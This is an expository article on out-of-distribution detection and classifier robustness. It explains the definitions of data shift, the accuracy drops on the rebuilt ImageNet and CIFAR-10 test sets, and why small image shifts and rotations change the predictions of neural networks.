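# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks and the fragility of classifiers under small data shifts

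## What counts as out-of-distribution data?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs to a machine-learning system that differ in source or kind from its training data. For a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs, a photograph of an airplane is OOD. By some definitions, so is a photograph of a dog in thick fog. Inputs that match the training data in both source and kind are in-distribution (ID).

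Research on the subject has two branches. One measures how much accuracy a system loses when its inputs change and looks for ways to reduce that loss. The other, OOD detection, develops rules that flag unfamiliar inputs so that the system can withhold its answer or hand the case to a person. Statisticians have studied outliers for many decades, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace the deep-learning version of the detection problem only to 2016. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign every picture to one class from a fixed list.

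### The test score and what it assumes

To build an image classifier, engineers start with images whose correct labels they know and split them into two sets. They use the larger one, the training set, to adjust the numerical parameters of a neural network until its answers mostly match the labels. They then count how many images the network labels correctly in the other, the test set. They keep the test images out of training because a large network can memorise the labels of its training images and still fail on new ones.

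The resulting percentage works as a forecast for the same reason that an opinion poll does. If the test images and the images that arrive later are random samples from the same population, accuracy on the first group estimates accuracy on the second. With 10,000 test images and a score of 95%, the sampling error is about half a percentage point either way. The forecast requires that p(x, y), the probability of meeting image x with correct label y, is the same in training, testing and use, and that each example is an independent draw. Statisticians abbreviate this as i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this condition the closed-world assumption in their survey of the field, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If the population changes, the half-point margin no longer applies, and a bigger test set from the old population does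 not help.

Three image collections recur throughout this research. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes two of them. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Of these images, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes, from beavers to tractors.

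The third, ImageNet-1K, is much larger. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), it contains 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test photographs in 1,000 classes, 120 of which are breeds of dog. The organisers gathered the pictures from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers to confirm that each one showed the intended object. Since the test labels are not public, researchers normally use the validation set as their test set.

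Even within ImageNet-1K, the closed-world assumption holds only roughly. The organisers collected the validation images up to three years after the training images, using a procedure meant to replicate the original. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found that the "canoe" class consists mainly of canoes in the training set and entirely of kayaks in the validation set. Of the 50 validation images for "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. Kisel and colleagues consider some such shift realistic because data in practice are never i.i.d.

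### From pixels to probabilities

A neural classifier processes an image in three steps. First, most of the network turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features, which are the output of the last layer before the classification layer. The classification layer then combines the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. Finally, the softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that sum to one.

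Suppose the classes are dog, cat and horse, and a photograph produces the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.94 for dog, 0.05 for cat and 0.02 for horse, which add up to 1 apart from rounding error.

When the same network receives a photograph of a teapot, it computes features and three logits as it would for any image, and softmax again returns three positive numbers that sum to one. The formula has no term for "none of these". If the teapot produces the logits 4, 1 and 0, the output is 94% dog. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 would give exactly the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The 0.94 therefore compares dog with cat and horse, and does not estimate the chance that the picture shows any of the three.

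A detector is meant to supply that estimate, or at least a usable substitute. It computes a single score from the image, the features or the logits, and flags the image as OOD when the score crosses a threshold. One simple detector flags images whose largest softmax probability is low, which relies on teapots usually yielding flatter probabilities than dogs. Researchers evaluate detectors with metrics such as AUROC and FPR95, which measure how well the scores separate ID images from OOD ones.

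### Two kinds of shift

The probability p(x, y) is the product of p(x), how often image x turns up, and p(y|x), how likely label y is to be correct for that image. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. For example, users might send blurred photographs to a cat-and-dog classifier trained on sharp daylight ones. Blurred photographs were rare in training and are now common, but the correct label for a blurred photograph of a dog is still "dog". Changes from handwritten to typed characters and from photographs to cartoons are also covariate shifts.

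In a semantic shift, the new images belong to classes that are absent from training, so p(y) was zero during training for every label that is now correct. For example, a classifier trained only to distinguish cats from dogs may receive an image of an airplane, which it can only mislabel as a cat or a dog.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent and illustrates them with driving. A vision system with no class for bicycles encounters a semantic shift when a bicycle appears on the road. Nightfall causes a covariate shift, in which the objects may all be familiar but look different, and accuracy is likely to drop. The two shifts can also occur together, as when a bicycle appears at night.

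These definitions are hard to apply cleanly because whether a class is new depends on how a dataset defines its classes. Krizhevsky's page says that CIFAR-10 excludes pickup trucks from both "automobile" and "truck", while CIFAR-100 has a class for them. A pickup is therefore a new class for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and "truck" counts as a wrong answer. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) describe a harder case in *ImageNet-OOD*. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat could be either a new class or an unusual example of an existing one.

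Covariate shift also has no sharp boundary, because it comes in degrees. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps. The accuracy of a ResNet-34, a standard image network, fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no obvious rule for deciding whether the images from the first step, most of which the classifier still labels correctly, are out of distribution. Guérin and colleagues wonder whether one of the dog images from the last step should still be labeled a dog. If it should not, p(y|x) has changed as well.

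The convex hull of the training examples, meaning the region between them, does not give a usable boundary for in-distribution images either. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new samples almost never fall inside this region in spaces with as many dimensions as images have. Ordinary test images would therefore count as out-of-distribution.

### Two demands on a system, and the link to safety

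In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed robustness to a change of distribution as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. They said that a system given data unlike its training data should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask for human input.

Later research has largely split these demands between the two shifts. Under covariate shift, the correct answer is still one of the trained classes, and the system should keep giving it. Researchers call this OOD generalisation or robustness. Under semantic shift, none of the trained classes is correct, so the system should recognise this and abstain. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a broad benchmark for detectors, accordingly counts a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution, because a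 classifier should still label it "dog".

The two aims can conflict. A detector that rejects everything unusual will also reject blurred photos of dogs that the classifier would have labeled correctly. In some applications that loss is acceptable. The survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues gives the example of medical image classification, where designers may want predictions only for images that match the training distribution exactly.

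This is a safety problem because the failures can be silent. Amodei and colleagues had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make confident errors on noisy ones. They worried that a classifier might give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody sends the case to a doctor, or that an automated agent might overload a power grid because it wrongly infers that a region needs more electricity. Their running example was a cleaning robot that learns on factory floors and then uses the same harsh chemicals in an office. More recently, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) points to malfunctions in self-driving systems and errors in clinical ones.

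After deployment there are usually few or no correct labels, so engineers can't measure accuracy directly. If only p(x) has changed, they can estimate accuracy on the new data by weighting each labelled training example by how much more common it has become, so that an image twice as frequent in use counts double. Amodei and colleagues note that this estimate becomes very noisy, with a variance that can be infinite, unless the old and new distributions are close. They also note that the assumption that p(y|x) has stayed the same can't be tested without the missing labels.

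### Three meanings of one term

Researchers use "OOD" for at least three different things, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call the detection task "notoriously ill-defined".

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data most often means data from a class that is absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one based on this idea. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. For example, cars are OOD for a dataset of labelled animals because the dataset never includes a car labelled "car".

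*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses a broader definition, which counts test data as OOD whenever p(x, y) differs between training and test. Taken literally, this definition applies to datasets rather than single images. If foggy photographs rise from 1% of the inputs to 20%, the distribution has changed, yet any one foggy photograph could have come from the training or the test data. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticise the broad definition and replace it with four narrower types. They worry that people may believe they have made general progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases.

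Under the remaining definition, an input is OOD if the classifier gets it wrong. Guérin and colleagues prefer the name "out-of-model-scope" for such inputs. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) defends the same criterion on practical grounds, since a blurred photo of a dog should be rejected only if the classifier mislabels it. Anyone with labelled test data can apply the criterion unambiguously, but the same photograph may be OOD for one network and not for another.

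For a cat-and-dog classifier, an ideal detector would behave as follows under each meaning.

| Input and the classifier's answer | OOD = new class | OOD = any change | OOD = classifier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog, "dog" | accept | accept | accept |
| Sharp dog, "cat" | accept | accept | reject |
| Blurred dog, "dog" | accept | reject | accept |
| Blurred dog, "cat" | accept | reject | reject |
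| Airplane, "dog" | reject | reject | reject |

The three columns match only in the first and last rows. Usage has not converged since. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, an introductory text from November 2026, defines OOD inputs as those whose labels do not appear in the training set or whose feature values fall outside it, combining the first two columns.

Experimental conclusions change with the definition. On the usual new-class benchmarks, complicated recent detectors had seemed clearly better than the simple rule that flags a low softmax probability. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky report that no modern detector beat that rule when the task was instead to find the classifier's errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true ID and OOD labels. On test sets with new classes, it still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because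 it accepted every ID image, including the ones the classifier had got wrong. On images with a covariate shift, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

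## How much accuracy is lost on a new test set built the same way?

The mildest change that researchers can test is a new set of images drawn from the same source by the same procedure as the original test set. If a test score predicts accuracy on new images, a classifier should score about the same on both sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets this way for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Every classifier they tested did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

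### Rebuilding the test sets

The CIFAR-10 images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that its makers gathered by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image back to its noun, because the nouns are unevenly represented within each class. The most common noun in the "airplane" class, for example, is "stealth bomber". They then looked for unused images filed under the same nouns. One author took the role of the students who had labelled the original images, and picked about 9,000 candidates using the original instructions. A second author took the role of the researchers who had checked the students' work, and removed unclear pictures. They sampled 2,000 of the remaining images, keeping the nouns in their original proportions, to form the new test set, CIFAR-10.1.

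For ImageNet, the researchers built a new test set to match the validation set. They downloaded 208,145 candidate photographs from Flickr, mostly from the year after the ImageNet collection ended. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 photographs and selected the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some of the old validation images, so the researchers could measure their selection frequencies too. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers then sampled ten new photographs with roughly the same distribution of selection frequencies as the old ones.

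Finally, the authors checked every image by hand. In one draft, about half of the great white shark images showed museum models or statues, so they replaced some of these with photos of live sharks. The finished set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. They ran no classifier on either new set until it was complete, so the choice of images could not favour any model.

| Classifier | Benchmark | Old test set | New test set | Drop (points) |
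|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best on CIFAR-10) | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| PNASNet (best on ImageNet) | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The best ImageNet model also lost six points of top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-scoring classes. Recht and colleagues equate that loss with about five years of progress in the field.

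### Three possible sources of the drop

Let S be the old test set and D the population that it samples, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its population. If A stands for a classifier's accuracy, the drop splits into three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The difference between the old and new scores has three parts. The adaptivity gap arises because researchers use test scores to decide which designs to keep, even though they do not train on the test images. If they try a hundred versions of a network and publish the best, part of its lead may be luck on those particular images. The distribution gap is the effect of any real difference between the populations behind the two test sets. The generalisation gap is the sampling error in the new score.

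Sampling error matters little, because with 10,000 images the 95% margin is at most one percentage point either way. The other two gaps are harder to separate because nobody can measure A(D) or A(D′) directly. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many classifiers from about a decade of research. Later models have gone through more rounds of selection on the old test set, so if overfitting to that set caused the drop, scores on the old set should keep rising while scores on the new one level off.

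The new scores did not level off. On CIFAR-10, none of the 34 classifiers moved by more than four places in the ranking, and the top four kept their order. Straight lines fit the scores well:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For ResNet-152, the ImageNet line gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, close to the measured 67.0%. A model that scores one point higher on the old set is expected to score 1.11 points higher on the new one. Overfitting should make the slope fall below 1 among the later models.

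The best CIFAR-10 model lost fewer points than the random-features model partly because it started with fewer errors. Its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's error rate slightly less than doubled. A slope above 1 therefore does not quite mean that better models are more robust.

### Testing for overfitting on digits and text

Recht and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison could miss one kind of overfitting. If reusing the test set had inflated every score by about the same amount, the rankings and slopes would look just as they do. To detect this, researchers would need unused test data from the original collection.

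The creators of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers have used since 1994, prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000. The other 50,000 were later lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed them from the original archive of handwriting samples. LeNet-5, an early image network, had an error rate of 0.82% on the released digits and 1.08% on the reconstructed ones. The error rate rose from 0.41% to 0.51% for the more modern ResNet-18, and from 0.37% to 0.53% for VGG-11.

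These differences are small, and some may be due to chance. The margin of error on the first LeNet-5 figure is 0.2 points either way, and an easy sample of 10,000 digits would have raised every model's score. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Yadav and Bottou attribute this to competing models being tested on the same images, so the effect of an easy or hard sample largely cancels out when researchers compare them. Four extra errors in 10,000 can be enough to show that one classifier is worse than another if the two otherwise fail on the same images.

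Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated the exercise with text. In the SQuAD benchmark, a model reads a Wikipedia passage and marks the words that answer a question. The F1 score measures, from 0 to 100, how much the marked words overlap with a correct answer. They built a new test set from other Wikipedia articles and ran more than 100 submitted models on it. Scores differed by 1.5 points on average, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.92. The slope is slightly below 1, but I don't see it as strong evidence of overfitting, because human scores fell about as much as those of the best model. XLNet, the best model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, and the researchers, answering the same questions by hand, fell from 95.1 to 92.4.

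The researchers then kept the procedure fixed and changed only the source of the passages. The models' average scores fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while human scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. Changing the source lowered these models' scores far more than years of test-set reuse had.

### Are the new images harder?

The distribution gap is therefore the most likely cause of the ImageNet drop. Recht and colleagues showed how sensitive the scores are to image selection by drawing two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs. All three sets contain hand-checked images and differ mainly in how often the workers had selected those images.

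| How the authors chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change from the old accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old validation images (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Choosing the easiest candidates therefore gives accuracy slightly above the old scores. The choice of selection rule changes accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest networks released after AlexNet.

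A simple model shows how harder images could produce such regular drops. Suppose that image difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that a classifier of skill s correctly labels an image of difficulty τ with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Its accuracy on the test set is then Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). Applying the inverse of Φ to this accuracy gives a score of (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is linear in s, so the old and new scores of all classifiers fall on a straight line. On this scale ResNet-152 drops from 0.78 to 0.44 and AlexNet from 0.16 to −0.15. Both drops are about a third of a unit, as if the new images were harder by the same amount for both networks. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

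The difference between the old and new CIFAR-10 test images is hard to detect. The best network trained to tell them apart was right 53.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Only 3,200 images were available for training, so a larger experiment might find a clearer difference.

### The selection-frequency objection

In the table, the old validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below ImageNetV2's 0.73. If selection frequency tracks difficulty, ImageNetV2 should have been no harder than the original, so the drop in accuracy is puzzling.

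*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found an explanation in the small number of workers per image. It compares the problem to matching two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A always lands heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that landed heads every time. Their records match those of pile A, but on the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time.

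The same thing happens with photographs. Most of the raw Flickr candidates are poor examples of their class, whereas the ImageNet organisers had already filtered theirs. A Flickr photograph selected by eight of ten workers is therefore quite likely a weaker picture shown to a generous group, while an old validation image with the same eight votes is more likely a good picture shown to a strict group. Matching the two by votes tends to pair a worse image with a better one.

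Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case in which α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies on Flickr. With n workers per image, the new set becomes a mixture of the intended distribution, with weight n/(n + α + β), and the unfiltered Flickr distribution. If α and β both equal 2, ten workers give a mixture that is 71% intended and 29% unfiltered. Forty workers would raise the intended share to 91%, and no finite number would bring it to 100%.

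They then measured the frequencies again, with 40 workers per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set went from slightly ahead to 4.5 points behind. Better-paid and more carefully screened workers may explain why both figures rose. But the bias also appears in the original data, where the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points when the authors repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten.

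To correct for the bias, they reweighted the new images to match the old selection frequencies and recalculated each model's accuracy. The average gap shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. This correction is still too small, because even 40 votes give a noisy estimate of an image's selection frequency. A standard method that estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The last figure depends on the most assumptions, but reweighting alone removes about half of the gap.

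The correction also lowers the slope of the ImageNet line to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the slope no longer shows that accuracy gains on the old test set are larger on the new one. It still shows no sign of the diminishing returns that overfitting would cause.

Some of the remaining gap may also be bias. Engstrom and colleagues point out that both the original and the later workers approved the old images, while only the later workers approved the new ones. If the two groups judged by slightly different standards, the old images would be more likely to fit their labels.

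The lost accuracy is still real, since the models' accuracy was 11.7 percentage points lower on the new photographs. The objection explains most of that loss, because the new photographs are slightly less recognisable as their class. The procedure was therefore less faithful than it looked.

### Several right answers, and how people score

Another part of the drop comes from how answers are scored. A photograph of a desk may also show a laptop, a keyboard and a mouse, all of which are ImageNet classes, but ordinary scoring accepts only one label. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) allowed 315 models one guess for each valid label in an image, and the gap between the two test sets shrank substantially. They attribute much of the drop to ImageNetV2 having a higher share of images with more than one valid label.

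A larger share of images with several valid labels can't by itself explain a drop that large. Anzaku and colleagues cite an estimate of 30.0% for the old test set and 34.4% for the new one. That difference can lower accuracy by at most 4.4 points, unless the images with one valid label, or those with several, are also harder in the new set.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) reviewed the labels on about 40,000 images and accepted any valid answer. To compare classifiers with humans, five of the researchers then practised on other ImageNet images, wrote a guide to the confusing classes, and labelled 1,000 images from each test set in shuffled order.

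| Labeller | Old images | New images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes (best model) | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Human A (lowest human score) | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Human E (highest score on the old images) | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

All the models still lost 5 to 8 points, while each person's scores on the two sets were within one point of each other. High scores don't explain why people were steadier, since Human A scored below AdvProp on the old images but above it on the new ones. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, which don't require telling dog breeds apart, FixRes fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, while no person lost more than two points.

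Five authors are a small and unusual sample, and three of them had seen the test images while reviewing labels. Shankar and colleagues had those three wait six months before training. The two who had never seen the images had equally steady scores. In an earlier, smaller trial by Recht and colleagues, nine graduate students labelled the CIFAR-10 images that models found hardest and did no worse on images from the new test set.

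Noise in matching the new images to the old ones and scoring against a single label per image explain much of the original 11-to-14-point drop. The corrections for these two problems may overlap, so their effects cannot simply be added. But people who know the classes label the new images as accurately as the old ones, so the models' remaining loss is not an unavoidable result of unclear pictures. The loss has also persisted since 2019. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 36 models had a mean accuracy of 72% on ImageNetV2 and 79% on the original validation images.

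The classifier that scores better on the old test images nearly always scores better on the new ones, so the old test sets are still useful for choosing between classifiers. They are much less reliable for predicting accuracy on new images. The statistical margin of error on an ImageNet score is under one point, but scores fell by more than ten points when researchers carefully tried to repeat the test.

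## Which small changes to an image cause errors, and why?

The photographs in ImageNetV2 differ from the old validation images in many ways at once, so it is unclear which differences caused the drop in accuracy. Other researchers have changed one property at a time and found that moving a photograph by a single pixel can change a classifier's prediction, and that noise, blur and unusual settings cause far more errors. These changes occur in ordinary use, unlike the perturbations an attacker designs to fool a particular classifier.

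### Shifts of a single pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. They made two copies of each image, differing by one pixel in position or size, and counted how often a network's top answer changed between the two. In one test, they cut a square out of the photograph and then cut a second square one pixel further along the diagonal. In another, they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. They also tried filling the background with colours from the photograph, and enlarging the photograph by a pixel instead of moving it.

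Azulay and Weiss tested two versions of VGG16, two of ResNet-50 and one of DenseNet-121 on pairs of image copies that differed by a small shift. Depending on the network, the prediction changed for 5% to 14% of the cropped pairs and 11% to 29% of the pairs on a black background. A person cannot see the difference between the copies. Both show the same object, so when the prediction changes, at least one of the two predictions is normally wrong. These rates are more striking because Azulay and Weiss did not search for the shift most likely to change each network's prediction.

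The rates are higher on black backgrounds partly because those images differ from the photographs the networks were trained on, which fill the frame. Azulay and Weiss raise this objection themselves, but reply that a recogniser that ignored position would give the same answer to any pattern and its shifted copy, even if the pattern was unfamiliar.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, repeated the test on newer networks with a more realistic shift. When a camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves the picture on one side and a new strip enters on the other. They imitated this by moving a 224-pixel window across a 256-pixel photograph, using only photographs in which the object stays inside every window. One of their networks, OpenCLIP, had trained on two billion image-caption pairs. AFC is a network whose design guarantees the same output if the strip that leaves on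 one side reappears on the other.

| Network | Label changes, random one-pixel shift | Label changes, worst one-pixel shift | Most similar image changes, worst one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

The last column tests the features instead of the label. Shifman and Weiss used each network's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether a shift changed the result. Their headline figure, that a one-pixel shift changes the result for about 40% of images, comes from this column. It probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because several of 1,300 pictures of golf balls may be almost equally similar, and a tiny change in the features can then change which one is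 most similar. Label changes matter more to most users and are much rarer, but they still happen, and training on a huge dataset did not reliably prevent them. OpenCLIP was no steadier than ResNet-50, and ConvNeXt-L, trained only on ImageNet, was slightly steadier than DINOv2, which was trained on far more images.

### Rotations and larger shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. They measured accuracy on one random combination of rotation and shift per image, on the worst of ten random combinations, and on the worst of a grid of 775 combinations.

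| Test images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of ten | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of the grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The bottom row counts an image as a failure if the network misclassifies even one of its 775 versions, so it describes an unlucky or hostile choice of angle. The second row is a better guide to ordinary use. Rotation caused most of the drop in accuracy in that row. On ImageNet, random shifts alone reduced accuracy to 73.2%, and random rotations alone reduced it to 67.9%. A 30-degree rotation is easy to see, so these changes are small only in the sense that people still recognise the object.

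Rotating or shifting a picture causes errors even when no part of it leaves the frame, so missing pixels are not the cause. When the researchers added a black border wide enough to keep everything in view, ImageNet accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 46.6% on random combinations of rotations and shifts.

### Why convolution does not prevent this

Most of these networks are convolutional. A convolution slides one small filter across the image and records how strongly the patch at each position matches the filter. If the object moves one pixel to the right, the map of matches also moves one pixel to the right and is otherwise unchanged. Many networks finish by averaging each map over all positions, and that average does not depend on where the peaks are. By this reasoning, a convolutional network should ignore shifts completely.

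The reasoning fails because of downsampling. To save computation, networks repeatedly shrink their maps, usually by keeping only every second position. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, shows the effect on a single row of numbers:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

A common form of downsampling, called max-pooling, takes the larger number from each successive pair, so the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is shifted one place to the left, with the first number moved to the end, the pairs become (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and max-pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The average of the output has doubled, although the pattern in the row is the same.

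Engineers call this aliasing. It occurs whenever a signal contains detail too fine for the spacing of the samples, and it also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards. Under the sampling theorem from signal processing, avoiding aliasing requires more than two samples per cycle of the finest detail, but standard networks don't follow this rule.

The problem grows with depth because each round of downsampling multiplies the spacing. In InceptionResNetV2, the total factor is 60, so convolution guarantees an unchanged answer only for shifts that are multiples of 60 pixels both across and down, or one in 3,600 possible shifts. Azulay and Weiss confirmed the role of depth by training small classifiers on the output of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed those classifiers' answer less than 5% of the time in the early layers, and more often in later ones.

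Networks that do not rely on convolution have a related weakness. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into a fixed grid of square patches before processing it. As a photograph slides across this grid, the probability DINOv2 gives to the correct class rises and falls in a regular pattern. Shifman and Weiss attribute this pattern to the patches.

### Why training does not teach it either

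Engineers normally train networks on random crops, which place the same photograph in many positions. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches a network to ignore position only for pictures that resemble the training set. ImageNet's photographers tended to frame a given subject in the same way, and nearly every Tibetan terrier appears in a centred close-up of its face. A network can fit such pictures perfectly without learning anything about a small terrier in the corner of a garden.

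A classifier's sensitivity to a small shift depends partly on how far the image already lies from the training data. Researchers scored each test image by how similar its features were to those of its ten nearest training images. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the answer for the most typical images, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even though the researchers made the shifted copies by cropping, as in training.

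### Attempts at a remedy

The standard fix for aliasing is to blur a signal before downsampling it. Zhang takes the larger number of each neighbouring pair at every position, replaces each result with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, and then keeps every second result. The two versions of the row above become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. They still differ, but their averages are now equal.

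In a ResNet-50, adding the blur raised the rate at which two shifted copies of an image received the same label by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the width of the blur. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Accuracy on ordinary images also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards information.

Blurring only partly solves the problem. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with small pictures on a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps between convolutions, which can create new fine detail after the blur. In their example, a row containing a single 1 becomes either 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0 after blurring and downsampling, depending on where the 1 started. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next step sets every number below 5 to zero,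 the totals become 0 and 6.

Removing all downsampling from a network prevents errors caused by shifting the image. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10, and shifts did not change its predictions at all. Its accuracy was about 80%, roughly the same as that of a version with downsampling. This approach requires too much computation for larger images.

Shifman and Weiss leave the network alone and change its input. Their method scores every 140-pixel square in a 224-pixel image with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring square to the classifier. After a small shift, the same square usually still wins, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. For an image of width n, a square of width k and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the chance that no shift changes the winner is at least

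((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

if the winner is equally likely to be anywhere. With these sizes and a one-pixel shift, that is (83/87)², or 91%. In practice the result was better, because the network often gives two different squares the same label. The worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for 1.2% of images instead of 6.6%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. The guarantee weakens quickly with distance, however, and is only 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels.

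In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, adding randomly rotated and shifted copies of images to the training data raised ImageNet accuracy on random combinations of rotation and shift only from 63.4% to 68.6%, and it lowered accuracy on unchanged images by ten points. Training on whichever of ten random versions of each image the network handled worst was more effective. It raised accuracy on the worst combination in a grid of rotations and shifts from 31.4% to 52.8% without lowering accuracy on unchanged images, but training took about six times as long.

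Another approach is to build the symmetry into the network. In an equivariant network, rotating the input rearranges the features in a known way. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) built a ConvNeXt that is equivariant to quarter-turns. These turns only rearrange the pixels of a square image, so they need no resampling. Trained from scratch on nine datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 images, the network was on average 10.3 points more accurate than an ordinary ConvNeXt.

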